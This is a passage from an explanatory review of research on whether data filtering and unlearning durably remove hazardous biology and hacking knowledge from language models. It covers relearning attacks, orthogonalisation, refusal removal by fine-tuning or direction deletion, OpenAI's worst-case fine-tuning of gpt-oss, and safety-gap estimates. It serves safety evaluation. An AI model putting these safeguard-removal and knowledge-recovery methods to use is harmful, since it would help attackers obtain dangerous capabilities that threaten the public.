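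Scale AI, reporting on joint work with several universities and research groups, warns that knowledge may persist in Evo 2's internal layers despite the filter and that common techniques can recover it. Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe the same work in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. If the warning is right, part of what fine-tuning seems to teach Evo 2 was already in the model. In the protein models, by contrast, performance on viruses depended mostly on having data from the family in question. Both results could hold, because Evo 2's developers still trained it on other viruses, such as those that infect bacteria.

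### Why do the results seem to conflict?

O'Brien and colleagues call their filter state of the art in resisting fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that theirs was "not durable". Much of the disagreement disappears when the costs are put on the same scale. The table assumes six operations per weight per token and uses Maiwald and colleagues' prices, which work out to about $3.30 per 10¹⁸ operations.

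| Filtered model | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Computing cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | 305 million | 0.055% | about $42 | resistance reported throughout |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | about 1 billion | about 0.3% | $47–79 | caught up |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010% | about 4 cents | caught up on loss |
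| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, filtering only | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | about 0.2 cents | caught up on loss |

Fine-tuning overcame the protein model's filtering at $80, about the cost at which O'Brien and colleagues stopped. They didn't test their own filter at $80, so it might have failed there too. The two teams also judge filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with unlearning, which fails sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues compare the cost of overcoming it with what an attacker could afford.

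The difference between the first row and the last is harder to explain. A filtered language model in one study had not caught up after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 3,000 times the 0.10 million that were enough in another study.

The choice between measuring **question accuracy and held-out loss** probably explains most of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, while average loss also improves as a model learns style and vocabulary, which it does from the first step. The teams have only partly tested this explanation. Glarou and Jaggi's exam results fit it, but the protein models showed the reverse order, recovering their ability to rank mutations with about a third of the computing needed to recover loss. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so anyone could track both measures during the same fine-tuning run.

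Each team has tested filter strength within its own set-up, and the effects are far smaller than 3,000 times. Removing medical words instead of whole documents increased the fine-tuning needed to catch up about ninefold in Rathi and Radford's tests and about twofold in Glarou and Jaggi's. In the protein models with 650 million weights, a filter that removed 42 times as many entries did only 1.6 times as much damage to viral predictions. Filtering mistakes and delays matter more. Rathi and Radford found that even a slightly less accurate filter was much less effective, and that starting to filter 40% of the way through pretraining cut the slowdown about tenfold. However, these last two results concern what the model failed to learn in pretraining, and nobody has shown that the amount of fine-tuning needed to teach it changes as much.

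**Model size.** Rathi and Radford found that larger models catch up after fine-tuning on a smaller number of tokens relative to their pretraining tokens, and Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. Part of the disagreement arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the same number of fine-tuning tokens was a smaller share of it, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. This effect was large in Glarou and Jaggi's results, where the share needed after document filtering fell about twelvefold from the smallest model to the largest, but the number of tokens fell by only a quarter.

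Some disagreement remains, because larger protein models did need more tokens. They learned faster per step, but filtering had left them further behind. None of the experiments used a model with more than 6.9 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. Passing 305 million tokens through a model of Kimi K3's size would cost about $17,000 by the same conversion, if every weight took part in every calculation. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through a filter, which would reverse the trend of filtering having a stronger effect on larger models.

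Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, tried several fine-tuning step sizes for each model and kept the one with which it caught up fastest. O'Brien and colleagues also tuned their attacks, but report results for a single step size, 0.00002. Rathi and Radford's best values were between 0.0003 and 0.001. The two teams scale step sizes differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a more aggressive attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models seems worth trying. None of these teams has tried one, or tested rewritten documents on a filtered model.

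PubMed papers and protein sequences are public, but Maiwald and colleagues' $80 figure excludes the cost of finding and sorting them. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data may be the main obstacle for an attacker. They point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, thousands of times the price of one fine-tuning run. No experiment has varied corpus quality to see how much of that money an attacker would need to spend.

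For text that is already public, most of the effort goes into selecting it, and that is becoming easier. Finding the relevant documents to filter them out is also most of the work of collecting them. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter removed.

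## When unlearned knowledge returns, was it learned or uncovered?

A filtered model has to learn a missing subject from the text it is later trained on. An unlearned model once knew the subject, so the same training might only restore access to facts still in its weights. Both models score higher after fine-tuning on biology papers, but the increase alone doesn't show whether the papers supplied the facts or removed whatever was suppressing them. If the facts are still in the weights, an attacker needs very little data to recover them, and that data may not even have to contain them.

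### How unlearning suppresses knowledge

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, updates a finished model to raise its loss on the forget set, the text whose content the developer wants removed. Glarou and Jaggi mixed the same kind of loss-raising steps into pretraining.

The loss on a token is −log p, which grows without limit as the probability p approaches zero, so the method has no stopping point and soon damages everything else. When Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried it on a small Llama model in *Unlearning That Lasts*, the score on the questions to be forgotten fell from 76% to zero, and the score on related questions the model was supposed to retain also fell to zero. Most developers therefore use gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on text to be preserved, called the retain set.

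RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It minimises

‖h′(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h′(retained text) − h(retained text)‖²,

where h and h′ are the activations of the original and the updated model at one layer, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term replaces whatever the model would normally compute from a biology text with the same meaningless vector, so later layers receive noise. The second keeps activations on other text as they were. Circuit-breaking is similar, but it only pushes activations away from their old direction and has no fixed target.

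Neither method checks whether the facts are gone. A small change that blocks the path from a fact to an answer satisfies both, and RMU usually makes only a small change. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) follow common practice by updating one matrix in each of three neighbouring layers. This changes about 2.4% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight models they used and leaves the rest identical to the original's.

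A model can retain knowledge even after it is trained to imitate a model that never had it, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model improved much faster than the oracle. They found the same effect with multiplication and division. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers on a test but perform very differently after a little more training.

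### Testing on different facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the training text had reported that, the unlearned weights should be no different except by chance.

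Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. They make the model unlearn a set of facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing the year of a treaty, for instance, doesn't help in guessing the year of an unrelated earthquake. They then split the facts at random into a training part T and a test part V, fine-tune the unlearned model on T, and ask it about V. If the model can answer questions about V again, the fine-tuning cannot have taught it those answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

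They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three kinds of knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. T contained 628 facts and V contained 157. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, and kept only versions that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on retained material. The unlearning used plain text, while the later training and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed merely by spoiling one format. Their measure was

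recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after training on T).

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and all three kinds of knowledge. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, training on T still brought back most of the forgotten years.

The 88% overstates how much knowledge returned, because the ratio includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the recovered one 52.8%, which is a recovery rate of 88%. After correcting for guessing, the original knows 47% of the answers and the recovered model 37%, so about 79% of the knowledge came back. A model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of 42% by guessing. The corrected figure is still far too high to say the knowledge was removed.

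The test also assumes that training on T wouldn't help a model that had never known V. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% on V, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They couldn't run the same check on the real facts, because Llama 3 had learned those in pretraining. For biology, the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* could be used as a comparison. Practice on questions from other fields barely raised their scores, so the effect is probably small there too.

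The one encouraging result also came from the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught to the model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but gradient difference and the wrong-answer method had recovery rates below 35%. If the model had known nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 26%, so little seems to have survived. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Success on TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark, may therefore be weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge from pretraining, because TOFU asks about invented authors that researchers first teach to the model by fine-tuning.

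Failure to recover V doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method suppressed each fact separately, training on T might leave V suppressed. Deeb and Roger tried to construct such a case. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, while trying to preserve the others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T raised it to 83%. The test therefore worked against fairly selective suppression, at least in this artificial case. It doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on one problem teaches something about the next.

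### Recovery from harmless text and from other subjects

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had shown something similar a few months earlier in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, using text that an attacker could easily find. In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Harry Potter material, made the model unlearn it, and then trained the model on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. The model began to name Hermione Granger again. In another, a model recovered the titles of books by invented authors from questions that never mentioned those titles. These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against light unlearning and less often as the unlearning went deeper.

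For hazardous subjects, the researchers chose 15 WMDP questions, looked up public articles on related topics, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background that answered none of the test questions. GPT-4 graded the unlearned model's free-text answers. In one published example, the grade was 8 before unlearning, 1 after, and 8 again after relearning from text based on two public articles. The grade measured how relevant the answer was to the question, so a return to 8 doesn't establish that the answer was correct. The model that wrote the background could also have added useful facts that weren't in the articles.

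Dang and colleagues avoid both problems by training on one subject and testing on another. They made Zephyr-7B unlearn biology and computer security together, using a close variant of RMU that adds a random vector to the activations instead of replacing them. They then trained an adapter on only five texts from one subject's forget set, making three passes with one text at a time, for a total of 15 updates.

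| Zephyr-7B | Biology questions | Computer security questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| After unlearning both subjects | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| Then trained on five biology texts | 59.0% | 33.6% |
| Then trained on five computer security texts | 58.1% | 42.3% |

The computer security texts came from software repositories and could hardly have taught the model biology. Yet they restored 84% of the biology score lost to unlearning, almost as much as the biology texts did. The biology texts restored only 46% of the lost computer security score. A single mechanism was probably suppressing both subjects, so undoing it for one largely undid it for the other. Wikipedia articles did not have this effect.

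Dang and colleagues also tried steering the activations towards a meaningful direction, such as the one associated with refusing a request. Five computer security texts then raised the biology score only from 26.2% to 28.1%. Another attack, orthogonalisation, raised it to 62.6%, so a tester who had tried only the five texts might have wrongly concluded that the biology was gone. Orthogonalisation finds the direction in which the unlearned model's activations differ from the original's and deletes it. This requires the original model, which a real attacker may not have and could use directly if they did. The attack is still informative as a test, because deleting one direction cannot add a subject's worth of facts.

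Asking a different question is sometimes enough to recover unlearned knowledge. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), researchers recovered facts from unlearned models without adding any knowledge, often more easily with questions that combine several facts than with direct ones. For example, a model that no longer names the country where someone was born may still name that country's capital.

 For example, a model that no longer names the country where someone was born may still name that country's capital.

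### Claims of lasting removal

Several defences against relearning have failed when other researchers tested them. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material to make fine-tuning harder. After a wide search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Singh and colleagues tested a method that combines unlearning with an optimiser meant to make the unlearning harder to reverse. Further training raised the score on forgotten questions from 15% to 58%, although the researchers say they could not get the method to work properly on their data.

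Their own method, JensUn, has some of the best published evidence of lasting removal. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to the forgotten questions while keeping its other answers close to the original's. It measures both with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where KL is the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this distance has a maximum, so long training doesn't wreck the model.

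Singh and colleagues tested it on 100 questions about five historical topics that the model knew from pretraining, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every rewording of the question. They then trained the unlearned models for 600 steps, either on 200 questions about unrelated facts or on 400 about neighbouring topics.

| Score on forgotten questions | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on neighbouring topics |
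|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 unlearning steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 unlearning steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

RMU looks fairly robust in this table, but when Deeb and Roger trained on other forgotten facts, they recovered most of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. So surviving these two attacks is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

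Singh and colleagues also ran a version of the different-facts test. They trained the JensUn model on the forgotten questions from two topics and tested it on the 60 questions from the other three. It answered three correctly after 200 steps, eight after 600 and nine (15%) after 1,000. The original model answered 76% of all 100 questions correctly. When they trained on up to ten of the Salem questions, the model recovered at most one of the rest.

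This is a much better result than Deeb and Roger found for any method on pretrained knowledge, but the attack was much smaller, using 40 facts where theirs used 628. At the batch size of the main tests, 1,000 steps would repeat each question 400 times, which may teach a model little beyond the questions themselves. The attack also trained on two topics and tested on three others, which is a harder transfer than a random split. JensUn may have removed most of the knowledge, or the attack may have been too weak to recover it. An attack using a random split of several hundred facts and a range of training settings would help to decide between these explanations.

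*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports a newer method that raises the model's uncertainty about each forgotten token until it passes a threshold, then leaves that token alone. The method held up well against people who can only send prompts, with two standard jailbreak prompts succeeding on 2–3% of questions. It did not hold up against fine-tuning. One pass over the forgotten data lowered its combined score for forgetting and general usefulness by 69% on average, in a single run for each setting. The unlearning sits in an adapter, and switching the adapter off restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a developer who published the model with the adapter as a separate file would be publishing the knowledge too.

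The 69% doesn't show that the facts had survived, however, because the attack trained on the very facts it tested. A model that had never known them would have learned some as well. To separate the two, a tester needs a reference model that never trained on the facts and gets the same fine-tuning:

excess recovery = s(unlearned model after fine-tuning) − s(reference model after fine-tuning).

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) shows why the reference model needs to be fine-tuned too. It studies knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as links between numerical representations of people, places and things. Even a model retrained without the forgotten facts recovered some of them after an update that contained none of them, presumably by inferring them from related facts.

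By this standard, some recent results are promising. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), researchers made models forget a tenth of a dataset and then fine-tuned them on a tenth of the forgotten part. One variant stayed close to a reference model throughout. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method resists relearning better than older methods when the attacker trains on the forget set itself, but less well than retraining would. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports less recovery even when the attacker can change every weight of a 3-billion-weight model. The last two papers used TOFU for these tests, so the facts came from fine-tuning and may have been easier to remove.

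*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's attack to WMDP questions and the years of events, a test closer to what a developer needs to know. The paper's addition to an existing unlearning method lowered accuracy on held-out facts after the attack, even when the models compared had seemed to forget equally well. This is an improvement, but it isn't evidence that none of the knowledge remains.

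A good score before the attack may even be a bad sign. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found on several models that the methods that looked best before relearning allowed the most recovery after it. It also found a case where the recovery had little to do with the forgotten subject. Gradient ascent had damaged Zephyr-7B so badly that its general accuracy was 26.3%, and the relearning attack raised that to 54.5% by partly repairing the model. The difference between repairing a model and uncovering a suppressed subject matters for studying how unlearning works, but not for an upper bound, because reachable capability includes any score that an attacker can restore.

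### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

If suppressed knowledge survives in the old weights, a developer can discard those weights and train a new model by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing teacher model. Lee and colleagues first unlearned a subject in the teacher, then distilled the teacher into a student that started from random weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it has little opportunity to acquire knowledge that no longer appears in them.

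Their experiment with the English-only oracle supports this explanation. A student with random starting weights, trained on the oracle's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The bilingual model had been trained to copy the same outputs and differed only in its starting weights, but it relearned Korean quickly.

The approach also worked when real unlearning methods replaced the oracle. Distilled students relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than the unlearned teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the worst case for the defender. The result depends on the teacher, though. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones. A better teacher solved 1.3% and 80%, and its student resisted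 relearning more than the RMU teacher's student did.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version, called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). More damage costs more to repair and leaves less to recover. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60–80% of the computing. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which matters because sorting a whole corpus is difficult. It also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

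The language and arithmetic models were tiny by current standards. The language models had around 100 million weights. For a model of Kimi K3's size, 60% of the compute needed for retraining would still be enormous. But developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, and applying unlearning to the large model first would add little compute. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did not include distillation or JensUn among the seven methods they compared with BLADE, so their attacks did not test either.

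At best, distillation would make the removed knowledge as hard to teach to an unlearned model as to one trained on filtered data. That would help, because filtering is more durable than unlearning, but fine-tuning with little compute overcame filtering in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models.

### What unlearning does to an upper bound

Let M be the original model and U its unlearned version, and suppose that an attack with cost b turns U back into something as capable as M. Anyone with a budget of B + b can run the attack and then do whatever a user of M could do with B. Provided the attacker has the few texts it requires, this gives

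R(U, D, B + b) ≥ R(M, D, B).

In Dang and colleagues' experiment, b was 15 updates on five texts, which is negligible compared with any realistic budget for study and training. Recovery is usually incomplete, which makes the inequality only approximate. But the measured recovery comes from a particular attack, and a better attack might restore the rest. Until a developer shows that the knowledge is gone, any upper limit for the unlearned model should be at least as high as the limit for the original.

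The starting point for the Zephyr model in *The WMDP Benchmark* is therefore the 65.5% it scored on biology before unlearning. Reading and further training could raise that score.

Ignoring this also distorts estimates of how much of a gain comes from elicitation and how much from acquisition. Suppose a tester trains an unlearned model on biology papers and its score rises from 27% to 60%. Dang and colleagues raised their model's score from 26.8% to 58.1% with no biology text at all, so in a case like theirs the papers would account for only about two of the 33 points gained. A tester who assumed that all 33 points were new learning would badly overestimate how much text and computing an attacker needs.

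Unlearning may still lower the limit for a closed model whose users can't fine-tune it, because the attacks that restored most of the biology score fall outside the budget. The best prompt-based attack that Dang and colleagues tried on the random-vector model raised that score from 26.8% to only 30.1%.

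## What happened when testers trained released models for the worst case?

The attacks on filtered and unlearned models cost at most a few hundred dollars, and most of their targets were small research models. A well-funded group could spend thousands of times as much on a far larger model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out what such a group could achieve. They trained the model to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

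### The assumed attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who knows how to train language models, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. That budget is at least 20,000 times the cost of one attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They also assume the attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would have little use for it.

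OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to decline harmful requests, so the researchers first added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general science scores held up. On a test that asks for long written answers about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it always refused, so that score didn't show how much it knew. After the full biology training, it beat the experts' score of roughly 20%.

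For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned. The training questions came from public and internal collections, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, so those parts could no longer serve as a test. The researchers also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at this task.

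For hacking, the researchers trained the model in a computer terminal on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

### The scores

Wallace and colleagues compared the trained gpt-oss with three open-weight models as released (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the trained gpt-oss did no better than o3, they could argue that it was below "High" too.

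| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (things experts know but seldom write down) | one point better | level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in protocols) | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers) | worse | no clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | worse | clearly better |

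TroubleshootingBench is the best of these for separating skill from recall, because it uses 52 protocols that biologists wrote out from their own laboratory work and that nobody could find online. Gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models on it even without the extra training, but the trained version was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols.

SecureBio ran four more tests, covering work with pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the trained gpt-oss scored about as high as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

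The hacking training achieved little. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either, as the model didn't browse in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general problems in how the model worked, such as waiting on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

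Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and to browsing. Removing refusals elicits knowledge the model already has, and browsing lets it study sources in context. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much new biology the weights could have absorbed from documents.

### Halved data and majority votes

Two of the study's negative results might seem to support an upper bound. The first concerns gpt-oss's pretraining, for which OpenAI had filtered out text about weapons and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether halving those datasets mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that did about as well on general science and mathematics but was trained without that cut. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology once they had removed its refusals, but the two models scored about the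 same.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little, at least quickly, by pretraining gpt-oss on more biology. That is plausible for ordinary biology. Loss usually falls slowly as training grows. With the invented slope of 0.05 from the medical example, halving the compute used on a subject multiplies the loss by 2^0.05, an increase of only 3.5%. Training on half of a large literature also covers most of its common facts many times.

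But halving the training text on a subject is a much weaker step than removing it, which did lower biology scores in *Deep Ignorance*. The two models in the o4-mini comparison may differ in many other ways that affect their biology scores, so the comparison isn't a twin experiment. It also doesn't measure what an attacker would gain from the weapons-related text that OpenAI filtered out. Wallace and colleagues say that putting those documents back might have raised the scores further.

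The researchers also tried using more computation at test time. They asked many copies of the model the same question and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise scores on the two biology tests they tried, Tacit Knowledge and TroubleshootingBench.

A majority vote only strengthens whatever tendency a model already has. If a model picks the right one of two plausible answers 60% of the time, a vote among 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time, but if it picks the right one only 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%. Over a whole exam, the gains and losses may cancel out. Voting also gives the model no new text, so its failure isn't evidence of what the model could do with better documents.

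Hacking is different because an attacker can often tell when an attempt has worked, and one success may be enough. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of challenges solved within k attempts as

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for repeated attempts that fail for the same reason. From their results they estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They think that many attempts could be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws in private, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. The reachable score thus depends on whether failed attempts have a cost, which a budget in dollars doesn't capture.

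### Why the result is not a ceiling

By the definition of R, the score of a trained model is another lower bound, because someone else may still find a better procedure. It is usually higher than the score of the released model, and so more useful. Wallace and colleagues, however, write that they wanted to understand "the ceiling for adversarial misuse". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidelines from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, similarly write that tests of this kind provide "tighter upper bounds".

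Wallace and colleagues name several possible weaknesses in their method. Their training sets were small and left out whole areas, such as newly discovered flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and other researchers had gotten better results with software that splits a task among several agents. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which is an inefficient way to teach a model facts.

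The result still supports a weaker limit on what attackers could do. OpenAI used its most effective internal training methods, and assembling some of its datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. If its researchers couldn't get gpt-oss past o3, few outsiders could have done so in August 2025. Barnett and Thiergart make this argument about testers who are more skilled than any likely attacker. It weakens over time because the weights of gpt-oss remain public while training methods improve. In 2026, for example, Han and colleagues published a recipe for teaching a model from documents, which anyone can now try on gpt-oss.

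Critics can also object that most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. This objection is stronger against high scores than against low ones, because a model that can't find the mistakes in a protocol probably lacks something a novice would need. Wallace and colleagues likewise treat poor results on hacking tests as a strong sign that a model lacks key skills. But a low score is reassuring only if the missing skill is necessary and the attacker can't supply it.

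### How dangerous, and compared with what?

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss rested on two separate questions. The absolute question is how capable the model could become in an attacker's hands. The marginal question is how much the release adds to what attackers can already download. For the same corpus and budget, the second can be written as

marginal capability = max(0, R(new model) − R(best existing open-weight model)).

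An extremely dangerous model can have a marginal capability of zero if an equally dangerous one is already public.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rival models as released, without training the rivals in the same way. They acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals, but argue that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so the comparison should overstate what its release added. This answers the marginal question well, provided that the rivals would also have improved with training, but it doesn't help with the absolute question. Both terms in the formula are lower bounds, so their difference isn't a strict bound either.

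They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance the frontier much. They also warned against judging a release only by how much it adds to what is already available. If each of ten releases is four points more capable than the last, no single developer adds much, but together they add 40 points. Tse and colleagues raise the same concern and recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

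### Removing only the safeguards

Few developers can repeat a study like OpenAI's. A cheaper test removes the safeguards and teaches the model nothing else. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, released software for this and tried it on the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose sizes range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They removed refusals either by fine-tuning on as few as 51 examples or by deleting an internal direction associated with refusing. They then estimated

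effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × share of dangerous requests answered.

The safety gap is the difference in this figure before and after the safeguards are removed. In the Llama models, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised the share of dangerous requests answered from under 5% for most models to as much as 95%.

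Here is the calculation for two models that each go from 5% to 95%:

| | Smallest Llama model | Largest Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| With safeguards | 55% × 5% = 2.8% | 85% × 5% = 4.3% |
| Without safeguards | 55% × 95% = 52.3% | 85% × 95% = 80.8% |
| Safety gap | 49.5 points | 76.5 points |

The gap widens with size because larger models contain more knowledge. With safeguards in place, both models look almost equally harmless, so tests of the released versions could miss the growth in capability.

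The score is crude. A model that guessed every answer but complied with 95% of requests would score 24%. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that multiplying a model's score on harmless questions by its willingness to answer dangerous ones will overstate the danger if the model is worse at the dangerous ones. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to ordinary questions by 10 to 30 points, which the multiple-choice test didn't detect. Deleting the refusal direction didn't cause this drop.

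Since the method adds no knowledge of the subject, the safety gap mostly reflects elicitation, meaning what someone could get from a model before giving it any new documents. Removing safeguards can cost very little, even for a large model. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises a 2026 study in which about $500 of fine-tuning removed the safeguards of Kimi K2.5 and apparently left nearly all its capabilities intact. Only one person has to pay this. Tse and colleagues note that once a skilled team publishes the altered model, people who could never have made the changes themselves can download it.

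### Who tested the 2026 releases?

OpenAI's approach has not become routine. The published accounts of several 2026 releases describe some testing, but nothing comparable to how OpenAI removed a model's refusals and then trained it in a dangerous field.

| Model | Testers | What they changed before the test |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | OpenAI, SecureBio | removed refusals, trained further on biology and hacking |
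| Kimi K3, July 2026 | British and American governments | no change described |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | security partners vetted for the purpose | no change described |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Moonshot | compared versions trained with and without security material |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed), November 2026 | SecureBio | used versions with fewer or no safeguards |

Developers may have run other tests without publishing them. Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Their account of GLM-5.3 describes a staged release instead. Security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions, then other users got access through a hosted service, and the weights came out last.

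The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 before anyone outside Moonshot could have trained it. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests they could run.

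Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks, so removing refusals might have made little difference.

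How much further training could have raised these scores depends partly on why they were low. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, the model's training data had a gap that public security material might fill. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones less in basic knowledge than in working reliably through long operations. A narrow collection of documents would probably do less to improve that reliability.

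### What Moonshot's next model showed

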